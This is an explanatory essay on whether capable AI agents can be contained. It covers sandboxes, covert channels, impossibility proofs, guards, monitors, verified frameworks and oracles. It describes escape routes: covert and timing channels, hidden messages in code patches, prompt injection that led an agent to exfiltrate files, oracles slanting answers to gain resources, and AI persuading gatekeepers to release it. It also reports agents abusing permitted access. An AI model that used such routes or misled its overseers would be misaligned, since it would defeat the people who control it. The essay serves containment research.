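# Whether capable artificial agents can be contained, and why safety by restriction breaks down

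## What is containment, and what would count as success?

In AI safety, containment means keeping an artificial agent's effects within bounds set by its operators, whatever the agent tries to do. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. With a chatbot that only answers questions, a person has to act on the answers, but an agent acts directly, so its errors can do damage before anyone has reviewed them. Containment is also called boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms.

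A programmer might ask a coding agent to repair a faulty program. The agent may read and change the files in one project folder, run the program and study the error messages, but it may not use the internet. Commercial products have similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs on a user's machine by default with no network access and with permission to write only in the current workspace.

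The coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment designed so that an agent's actions have no effect outside it. The operating system blocks any command to change a file elsewhere on the disk, whether the command comes from the agent or from a script or program the agent started. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced such a sandbox for the company's coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, explains why the limits on file and network access depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's secret keys if network access were open, or escape the sandbox and gain a network connection if file access were open.

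Safety by restriction means limiting what an agent can reach, say or do. Alignment means making an agent's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. An aligned coding agent would stay off the internet because the programmer asked it to, while a contained one would stay off because it has no connection. Containment is appealing largely because it doesn't require knowing the agent's aims. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wanted a container for safely and reliably testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, even when nobody yet knows the system's motives and abilities.

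### What operators can restrict

Access restrictions limit which files, machines, networks and passwords an agent can reach. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, the host computer it must not escape into or damage, and the network. The strictest way to restrict access to something is to remove it. The cloud version of Codex, for example, makes passwords and other secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

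Restrictions on communication limit what an agent can say, and to whom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. A stricter design would let it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits, so ten such answers convey at most 20 bits, far too few for a persuasive speech or a working program. Babcock and colleagues grant that such a limit would keep an AI from persuading people to release it, but add that it would severely reduce the system's usefulness.

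An operator can also leave the agent's access in place and restrict its actions. The coding agent may have access to the project folder but not have permission to delete anything in it. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, offers this setting, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). The agent may also have to wait for a person's approval before taking certain steps. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for these two restrictions. Its "sandbox mode" sets what the agent can technically do, and its "approval policy" sets when the agent has to stop and ask.

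The remaining restrictions concern what the model knows or will do. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions so that the system can block dangerous ones. Anthropic regards these measures as inherently weaker than limits in the environment. Models are probabilistic, so training and classifiers only influence what an agent tends to do, whereas removing its network connection blocks network access whatever the model outputs.

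### Limiting abilities and choosing aims

The best-known classification of AI safety methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI that far exceeds human ability. The book separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which influences its goals.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes four capability controls. Boxing reduces contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires are hidden tests, and a system that fails one is switched off. Bostrom also includes incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. These fit the label loosely because they don't limit the AI's abilities.

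EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four ways to shape a system's motives instead of restricting what it can do. Direct specification means writing down the rules or goals. Domesticity means giving the system modest aims. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for the system to work out the right values. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable.

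The sandbox around the coding agent is clearly boxing. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify, because it restricts what the agent will do by changing its dispositions, which is close to motivation selection.

Bostrom held that developers would need one set of methods or the other in place before an AI reached superintelligence, because afterwards, according to a summary at IEET, it might be impossible to constrain. According to the reading-group guide, capability control would probably not be enough. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without letting people use its full capacity, so a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could overtake it. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more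 stable situation.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists met the main technical problem of containment decades earlier, in ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Existing protection could stop the program from reading files that the customer had not opened to it, but it was harder to stop the program from passing the data it had rightly received to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and asked for a solution that would hold for any program, including one written to leak. Leaks are harder to detect than malfunctions because they generally leave no evidence, such as wrong results.

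Lampson sorted the ways out into three types of channel:

- Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and somebody else can read, at once or later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that have to leave, such as the bill for the program's services. A dishonest program could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount charged.
- Covert channels are paths that carry information although nobody intended them for communication. By varying how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, a program changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can read those changes as a message.

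The last of these is noisy and may be very slow, but encodings from information theory still get a message through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to contain it. Lampson called this rule total isolation and dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak. The workable rule lets a confined program call others if they are themselves confined or if the customer trusts them. The operating system's designers must then find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. Closing covert channels also adds the most overhead, since the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic to hide its activity. According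 to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones slows the system unreasonably.

Lampson therefore proposed the less demanding goal of limiting a covert channel's capacity and accepting some leakage. If a channel carries at most *C* bits per second, it leaks at most *C* × *T* bits in *T* seconds. At one bit per second, it could leak about 75 kilobytes in a week, or tens of pages of plain text. A customer with a huge database might accept that, but a 256-bit secret key would leak in a little over four minutes.

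Even with the network off, the repaired program gives the coding agent a legitimate channel, because the programmer will later run it, quite possibly on a machine with an internet connection. Lampson's problem concerns only the flow of information, but an agent can also do harm in other ways. Babcock and colleagues add several requirements for a container used in testing. The AI must not be able to control the logs or remove its tripwires. A repeated run on the same inputs must give the same result, and the staff must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. Babcock and colleagues also point out that disconnecting the computer from every network does not protect the test data or the hardware.

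### How a barrier fails

Suppose the programmer discovers that the coding agent has sent private files to a stranger. Several different histories could lie behind this.

A containment failure is a breakout if the agent defeated a barrier that was in place, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox software, and an open path if the barrier was missing or wrongly set up. Codex, for example, has one setting that turns the network on and another that confines traffic to approved addresses. A user who turns on the first but overlooks the second leaves an open path, because the agent then has unrestricted access to the outside.

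In misuse of permitted access, every barrier works and the agent does harm through access that its operators deliberately gave it. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a "gym agent" that cancelled a reservation it should not have touched. The agent was allowed to use the booking interface, and its permissions did not limit whose reservation it could change, so stronger isolation would not have helped. Anthropic reports a related case in Claude Cowork, in which the "sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to send a user's other files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which the network filter had to allow because the product could not function without it.

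Finally, the agent may have been let out by a gatekeeper, a person who decides whether an agent gets more access or whether its action goes ahead. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* divides the problem into preventing an AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing someone to release it. The agent may not need to persuade anyone. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

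Both the repair and the lesson depend on the cause of the failure. A breakout is evidence of what the agent can do, and the repair is a stronger barrier. An open path is evidence about the operators, who could have found it by checking their settings. Misuse needs narrower permissions, which a better sandbox cannot supply. An incident can combine these causes, as when an agent passes through a badly configured filter and then breaks into a well-defended machine behind it.

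### Success for which agent, and for how long?

To judge whether a barrier can hold, we need to specify which agent it is meant to contain, what access that agent has, how long the barrier must last and how much failure is tolerable.

The agent matters because sandboxes are software, and software has flaws. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws within the previous two years. A sandbox that holds an agent prone only to blunders can still fail against one that can find such flaws. Access matters because each permission gives the agent something else it could misuse.

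The tolerable chance of failure has to be set together with the length of time a barrier must hold. If a barrier fails with probability *p* on each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is about 5% in a test of 500 tasks and above 99% over 50,000 tasks. Real tasks are not independent, because an agent that learns from failed attempts raises the risk and operators who repair flaws lower it. The tolerable chance also depends on the damage a failure could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access.

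A laboratory that needs a barrier for only one week of testing can disconnect the machine, keep staff on watch and wipe everything afterwards. Containment succeeds if nothing harmful gets out and the test results are trustworthy. This is all Babcock and colleagues want from it. They call it "not a long-term solution" and see it as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value or being willing to accept correction. But their earlier paper points out that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

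A barrier meant to hold a superintelligence forever would have to work even though nobody knows the limits of the agent's ability. The agent's owners want useful output, so they must keep some channel open. The risk has no end date, and a single failure might be beyond repair. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that rules or physical confinement would let people use superhuman machines safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

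At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner, and a week is about 19,000 years. Whether a week of testing is short therefore depends on the agent's speed. The argument is an analogy, though, and it relies on a prisoner who thinks enormously faster than its masters and wants to leave, and on masters who act on its advice. It doesn't show what a barrier can do against an agent without that speed. The known impossibility proof likewise leaves open the case of one agent with a fixed task and a deadline, because it concerns all possible programs. Vinge also rejected rules built into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous versions.

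For two decades the question was mostly hypothetical. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues still thought that an AGI smart enough to cause concern could be many decades away. By 2025 UK AISI was distributing sandboxing tools to people who test agents, and Anthropic was shipping a sandbox to ordinary programmers. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had become routine. Three months later, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named monitoring, alignment and security measures as three separate safeguards for its own research. It also stated that, with the network barrier in place, compromising any one workload or supporting service must not alone give unauthorized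 access to the internet or other internal networks.

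## What has been proved about containment?

Researchers have proved that some kinds of containment are impossible and that others hold under stated conditions. The best-known impossibility result comes from computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

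### The halting problem

The proof rests on a 1936 theorem by Alan Turing. Some programs finish, or halt, such as one that counts down from ten, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. Other programs are much harder to classify. One could check the even numbers above two in order and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

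A solution to the halting problem would be a program, Halt(*T*, *I*), that takes any program *T* and any input *I*, always finishes, and correctly answers whether *T* halts on *I*. Running *T* and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year may halt the next day.

Suppose somebody has written Halt, a program that correctly predicts whether any program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the prediction is "halts", and halts if the prediction is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, whatever Halt predicts will be wrong, so Halt cannot exist. Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so people can still predict what particular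 programs will do.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), where *R* is the AI's program and *D* is its input, the state of the world. Harm returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), disables the program when Harm returns TRUE and otherwise lets it run. Containment in this sense needs a version of Harm that always finishes and never errs. Such a function would also solve the halting problem:

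1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, with *T* isolated from the outside world so that running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm gets to HarmHumans() only if *T* halts. It therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
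4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer is TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such function exists. If *T* is the search through the even numbers, anyone who could always tell whether HaltHarm is dangerous could also tell whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and that its input includes everything such a machine could run. Judging the superintelligence then means judging all programs, so containment is incomputable.

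The published version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* adds a concession, missing at that point in the 2016 version, that engineers often handle incomputable problems with approximate methods. In the best case, operators would then face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is much weaker than the title's claim, and the theorem doesn't settle whether containment is possible for an operator who can tolerate one failure in a million.

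### Does the theorem apply to a particular AI?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. It traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. But a particular program can be easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Developers need to understand the particular program they have built, and they can write it to be easier to check.

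Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

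The reply is logically sound, but it fits some agents better than others. The coding agent in the earlier example writes and runs new programs all day, and nobody has fixed in advance what they may compute. CSER also grants that predicting a complex AI may be very hard in practice, even if no theorem shows it to be impossible.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows that researchers can make progress on particular cases of a problem that is impossible to solve in general. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its number of internal states and then halts. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. They noted that researchers had not settled even the five-state case, in which the leading candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps and about 40 rival machines remained unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved, with a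 computer checking the proof, that the leading candidate was a busy beaver, though the general problem remains undecidable.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the same observation even though he believes that AI cannot be fully controlled. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", but he doubts that this limitation will help much. He estimates that 1% of researchers are safety-minded, because a leading machine-learning conference drew over 10,000 people while its safety workshop drew at most about 100. Even if each safety-minded researcher were ten times as productive as a colleague, they would together have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91% of cases, he argues, people would face an arbitrary AI.

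This calculation uses "arbitrary" in two senses. A careless laboratory still produces one particular program, which other people can examine, restrict or refuse to run. That program may be too complicated for anyone to verify, but Rice's theorem does not prove that it is.

### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that does not depend on the halting problem. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to a gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that a workout would be good for the passenger.

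He offers a paradox against explicit control. If a person orders an AI to "Disobey!", the AI breaks the order whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves people with no control, and the two middle types trade some safety for some control. He concludes that people cannot be completely certain of having both safety and control.

Yampolskiy supports this with impossibility results from other fields. Conant and Ashby, for example, proved that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must contain a model of the system it regulates, and Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. He adds that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would have to be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

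The paradox shows that no machine can obey contradictory orders, but this has little bearing on containment, which concerns a machine's effects rather than its obedience. The arguments about modelling and prediction apply to steering a superintelligence, but a barrier such as cutting the network connection works without anyone having to predict what the agent would have done. On containment itself, Yampolskiy mostly cites expert opinion, including David Chalmers's view that a leakproof system is impossible or at least pointless.

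His most important disagreement with the optimists is about how much risk to accept. He allows that a system with some autonomy and some control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But he thinks partial safety is no safety when the possible loss is human extinction. By that standard, even the small error rate in Alfonseca and colleagues' concession is too high.

### Refusing what nobody can certify

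The function Control has to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A cautious operator could give up the second requirement and run only programs that have passed a check.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study guards, which are programs that inspect each output of a language model before anyone uses it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. If a sound guard blocked only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by listing them as exceptions, and the resulting guard would itself be such an algorithm.

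Safety is therefore possible, since a guard that blocks everything is sound, but a sound guard also blocks harmless outputs. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens, because the infinitely many harmless outputs that the guard blocks may be rare in use. For any pattern of use and any probability, however small, some sound guard blocks a harmless output less often than that, although no single algorithm can construct all these guards. A low average error rate is less reassuring when a guard is not sound, because an attacker who looks for the errors may find them much more often than an ordinary user would.

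Limits on length and time also change the problem. If every output has a maximum length, the forbidden outputs form a finite list and an exact guard exists in principle, though checking against the list might take an enormous amount of computation. An operator can find out whether a program takes a forbidden action in its first million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, raised a practical objection in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. If an analysis never finished, its users couldn't tell whether it was still working, which would make the algorithm "unusable". A time limit deals with this by blocking any program whose check hasn't finished by the deadline. Some harmless programs will then never run, as Amer and colleagues' theorem implies.

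### Blocking an action without predicting it

A monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if the operator can list the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action in time to stop it. The monitor lets the program run until its next action is on the list, then stops it.

HaltHarm shows the difference between predicting harm and stopping it. No one can determine in general whether the program will ever reach HarmHumans(), but a monitor doesn't require that prediction. It lets *T* run indefinitely and stops the program at the first harmful action, if there is one.

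This works only when the harm is an action someone can name in advance. If the harm lies in the content of a message or file, the monitor has to judge that content before it goes out, which is the original problem again. For example, a monitor that keeps the coding agent off the network still cannot decide in general whether the repaired program will do damage once the programmer runs it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray 2026) makes a similar distinction for an assistant that sends email and moves money. A gate that checks each action beforehand can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, because it only has to keep a running total. It can also stop all further sending once the user has withdrawn permission. But it cannot exactly enforce a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because a fallible classifier has to decide what counts as personal data.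 For a given body of information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and adding software that uses the same information cannot improve on it.

Even a gate that makes no errors of judgment cannot enforce some rules. For example, it cannot ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because a payment cannot be recalled once it has gone out. Ray also warns against measuring a gate's errors on recordings of an agent that had no gate, because an agent may try something else after being blocked, and the recordings contain none of those attempts.

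### A machine-checked container

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a working but deliberately small agent framework with an interface of four types of action. An agent framework is the ordinary software that carries out the actions a model chooses. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a set workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

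The proof assumes nothing about the model's aims or abilities. Moon and Varshney wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the model as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. The checker accepts the proof only if the framework follows the policy for every action the model could return.

Let *s* be the framework's state before a step, *a* the model's action, *e* the resulting event at the boundary and *s*′ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). The theorem is that this condition holds at every step for every sequence of actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …. A forbidden action produces an event with no outside effect.

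The proof compares a detailed model of the framework with a simpler abstract model that obeys the policy. The two models start in matching states. Whenever the detailed model takes a step, the abstract model can take a corresponding step in response to the same action, after which their states match again. By induction, every run of the detailed model corresponds to a run that obeys the policy. The proof therefore covers every sequence of actions, including the cleverer ones that a more capable AI can choose.

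This theorem concerns only events at the framework's boundary and, unlike Harm, involves no forecast of what happens to people. It depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the condition that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover direct calls to other software, bugs in the Python runtime or the operating system, timing effects, hardware faults, or the truthfulness of what the agent writes. Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox underneath the framework to limit the damage from whatever the proof leaves out.

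The policy can also be wrong. A proof would not have stopped the gym agent described earlier if the policy had approved its booking tool without further limits. A rule can even be true only because it applies to nothing, as "every recorded visitor had a pass" is true of a building that records no visitors. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and in one version of the experiment a model left blank a field that the safety condition was supposed to govern. The condition was then empty in this way, but it still passed the proof checker and three further quality checks.

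The experiment covered only four runs on two agent designs, though checking each path took under three seconds. Whether the method will scale to commercial agents depends largely on their interfaces. It gives a strong guarantee when the agent is limited to a short list of narrow actions, but almost none when the agent can run any command, because nearly everything of interest then happens inside a single permitted action. The coding agent needs an interface almost that broad.

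### When the hardware differs from the model

The best-known verified barrier is seL4, a small kernel, which is the core of an operating system and keeps programs out of one another's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof did not cover the hardware, which it assumed to be correct, and Moon and Varshney compare their own omissions to this one. A 2013 proof showed that seL4 can stop information from passing between separated programs through storage, but it did not cover information passed through timing.

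In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, modern processors carry out some instructions before confirming that the program needs them and has permission for them. If either condition fails, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work still left traces in the processor's cache, a small fast memory. A program could detect these traces by timing its own operations and use them to infer data it had no permission to read. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, while Spectre affected nearly all the major designs.

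The theorems about seL4 remained true after these discoveries, but they described a processor without such side effects, and many real processors had them. On those machines a kernel could meet its specification and still leak secrets through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, which the people writing the proofs had not modelled. A proof moves the risk from the code to the assumptions, which are fewer and easier to list, but somebody still has to check them against the physical machine.

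### Filters weaker than the model

A proof about actions does not rule out harmful text, so developers also filter a model's prompts and outputs, for example with classifiers. Amer and colleagues' theorem concerns whether a perfect filter exists. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter can work with a practical amount of computation.

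Ball and colleagues considered filters that cannot see inside the model and run much faster than it. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless ones. The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking, and its owners could use it in place of the model.

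This result requires time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Two other versions defeat stronger filters, including any whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. One requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but assumes that the model and the attacker share a secret. The other requires public-key encryption and a model that has the matching private key.

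The result for outputs also relies on time-lock puzzles, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this result, an "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult determines which outputs are harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the reason, which is that any way of computing harmfulness would itself serve as the filter. The theorem is therefore about harm that is hard to recognize, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

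They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they proved only that such filters fail for some models. They grant that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter on a deployed model will fail. It also does not apply to a container that checks actions, because that container can block access to a forbidden file however well the request is disguised.

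### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Solving the standard time-lock puzzle involves squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the two primes has a shortcut, so a large quantum computer, or any other fast way of factoring, would break the puzzle. Newer puzzles rely on Learning With Errors, a problem in which small random errors hide the solution to a set of equations. Cryptographers expect this problem to withstand quantum computers.

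Such puzzles have been solved sooner than intended. According to *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026), one meant to last until 2034 was solved in 2019. Most of these puzzles require a fixed number of computing steps, which faster hardware completes sooner. This only slightly weakens Ball and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem compares the filter's computation with the model's, and faster hardware can speed up both.

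News from late 2026 is more relevant. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, by the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), describes an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to resist quantum computers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also made separate, unpublished findings, which led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026), reported that companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. It also reported that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and Zvi likewise rejects the word "cracked".

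The theorem still holds after these results, though they reduce confidence in the particular puzzles that support it. It requires some secure time-lock puzzle, one-way function or public-key system, and breaking one design does not show that every design fails. Nobody has proved that P equals NP, meaning roughly that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Such a proof would rule out one-way functions and public-key encryption. If the theorem's assumptions did fail, the case against filters would lose one proof, but that would not guarantee that filters work. The failure would also directly weaken containers, because the encrypted connections and signed software updates that protect them rely on cryptography.

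## Why does making an agent useful weaken the barrier around it?

An agent is useful only if its output reaches people and changes something they know or do. The barrier around it therefore needs an opening for that output, which can also mislead people or carry something harmful. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers used this point to argue that perfect containment is unattainable. He imagined developers building an advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and watching it there until they knew whether it was safe.

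### Chalmers's argument

The argument begins with information:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At the very least, they must be able to observe it.
2. Anyone who observes it receives information from inside the container.
3. A useful AI therefore lets some information out, and an AI that lets none out is pointless.

These steps are hard to dispute, but they establish little, because the information might be no more than a green light on a control panel. Chalmers needs further premises to get from a leak to an escape:

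4. The people who built the container can open it, and they have a reason to, because many of the AI's benefits depend on wider access.
5. What they observe influences whether they open it.
6. An AI far more intelligent than people, with some knowledge of their psychology, could work out what would lead them to open it.
7. If such an AI wants to get out, it will.

The AI might describe the diseases it could cure and the lives it could save. It might not need to talk, since it could behave as its observers hoped it would.

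The argument depends most on step 6, which assumes that every group of guards would open the container in response to something the AI could do. Guards with no means of opening it would be a counterexample, though they would also have given up the benefits in step 4. Step 6 doesn't apply to systems of roughly human ability, and Chalmers thought that simulated worlds could let people study those systems safely for an initial period.

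He also saw that information must not leak in. Developers would have to avoid talking to the AI, keep human writing away from it and remove signs that somebody had designed its world. Today's language models fail this condition from the start, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Aligning a system makes the condition even harder to meet. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI can learn what people value only from information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

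### Oracles

An oracle's only useful output is its answers to questions. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An answer is itself an action, which the oracle can choose for its effects. An oracle that aims at accuracy might slant an answer so that people give it more computing power for later ones. If it aims to answer as many questions as possible, it might steer people towards easy ones. Operators can mix in questions whose answers they already know, or compare several differently built systems' answers to the same question. These checks catch an oracle that lies often, but are weaker against one that lies only when confident that nobody can check.

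A later design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing people. The system hides a random selection of the oracle's answers from everyone, waits until the truth is known, and scores the oracle on their accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. Asked for next month's wheat price, it does best by predicting the price that would occur if nobody saw the prediction, and it gains nothing by moving the market. The design suits forecasts, whose outcomes become known without the oracle's help, much better than requests for a new drug or program. It also relies on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers intended, so it is partly a form of alignment.

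### Limiting how much an agent can say

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to make Chalmers's problem precise. He ranked the possible limits on communication from unrestricted conversation to complete silence, and recommended an intermediate level with restricted questions and answers. He expected this to delay the dangers of a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it.

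The levels differ widely in how many bits the agent can emit. An oracle that answers 100 yes-or-no questions a day emits at most 36,500 bits in a year, or about 4.6 kilobytes, roughly two pages of plain text. A coding agent that delivers a single 20-kilobyte patch (a set of changes to a program) emits up to 160,000 bits, more than the oracle can emit in four years.

Only part of that capacity goes into making the program work. A programmer can rename a variable or swap two independent lines without changing what the program does, and each such choice could carry part of a hidden message. An operator could remove some of this freedom by asking for shorter patches or rewriting them in a standard style. But the agent would still choose the working instructions, which the programmer needs. Coding agents often also need a way to bring data in. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a service that supplied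 them with software packages, which they later abused.

Military computer security had already settled for limiting leaks instead of eliminating them. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, graded computers that held secrets for users with different clearances. To earn the higher grades, designers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate at which each could carry information.

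The Orange Book set three thresholds:

- It classed a channel above 100 bits per second as high, because many older terminals ran at about that speed. A system that could leak secrets as fast as a terminal displayed text hardly deserved to be called secure.
- It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because reducing them further could be very costly.
- It advised that systems should be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

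A channel at the limit of one bit per second passes 86,400 bits in a day, more than twice what the yes-or-no oracle emits in a year. The department could accept this because it was mainly weighing what it would take to close a channel against how much data might leak, but the limit doesn't measure how much influence advice has.

### Limiting what an answer can decide

Suppose engineers ask an oracle whether a dam can safely stay full during a storm. The answer is one bit, but if it is a false "yes" and the engineers act on it, a town could flood. Even a terabyte of simulated weather maps would do no harm if nobody acted on them.

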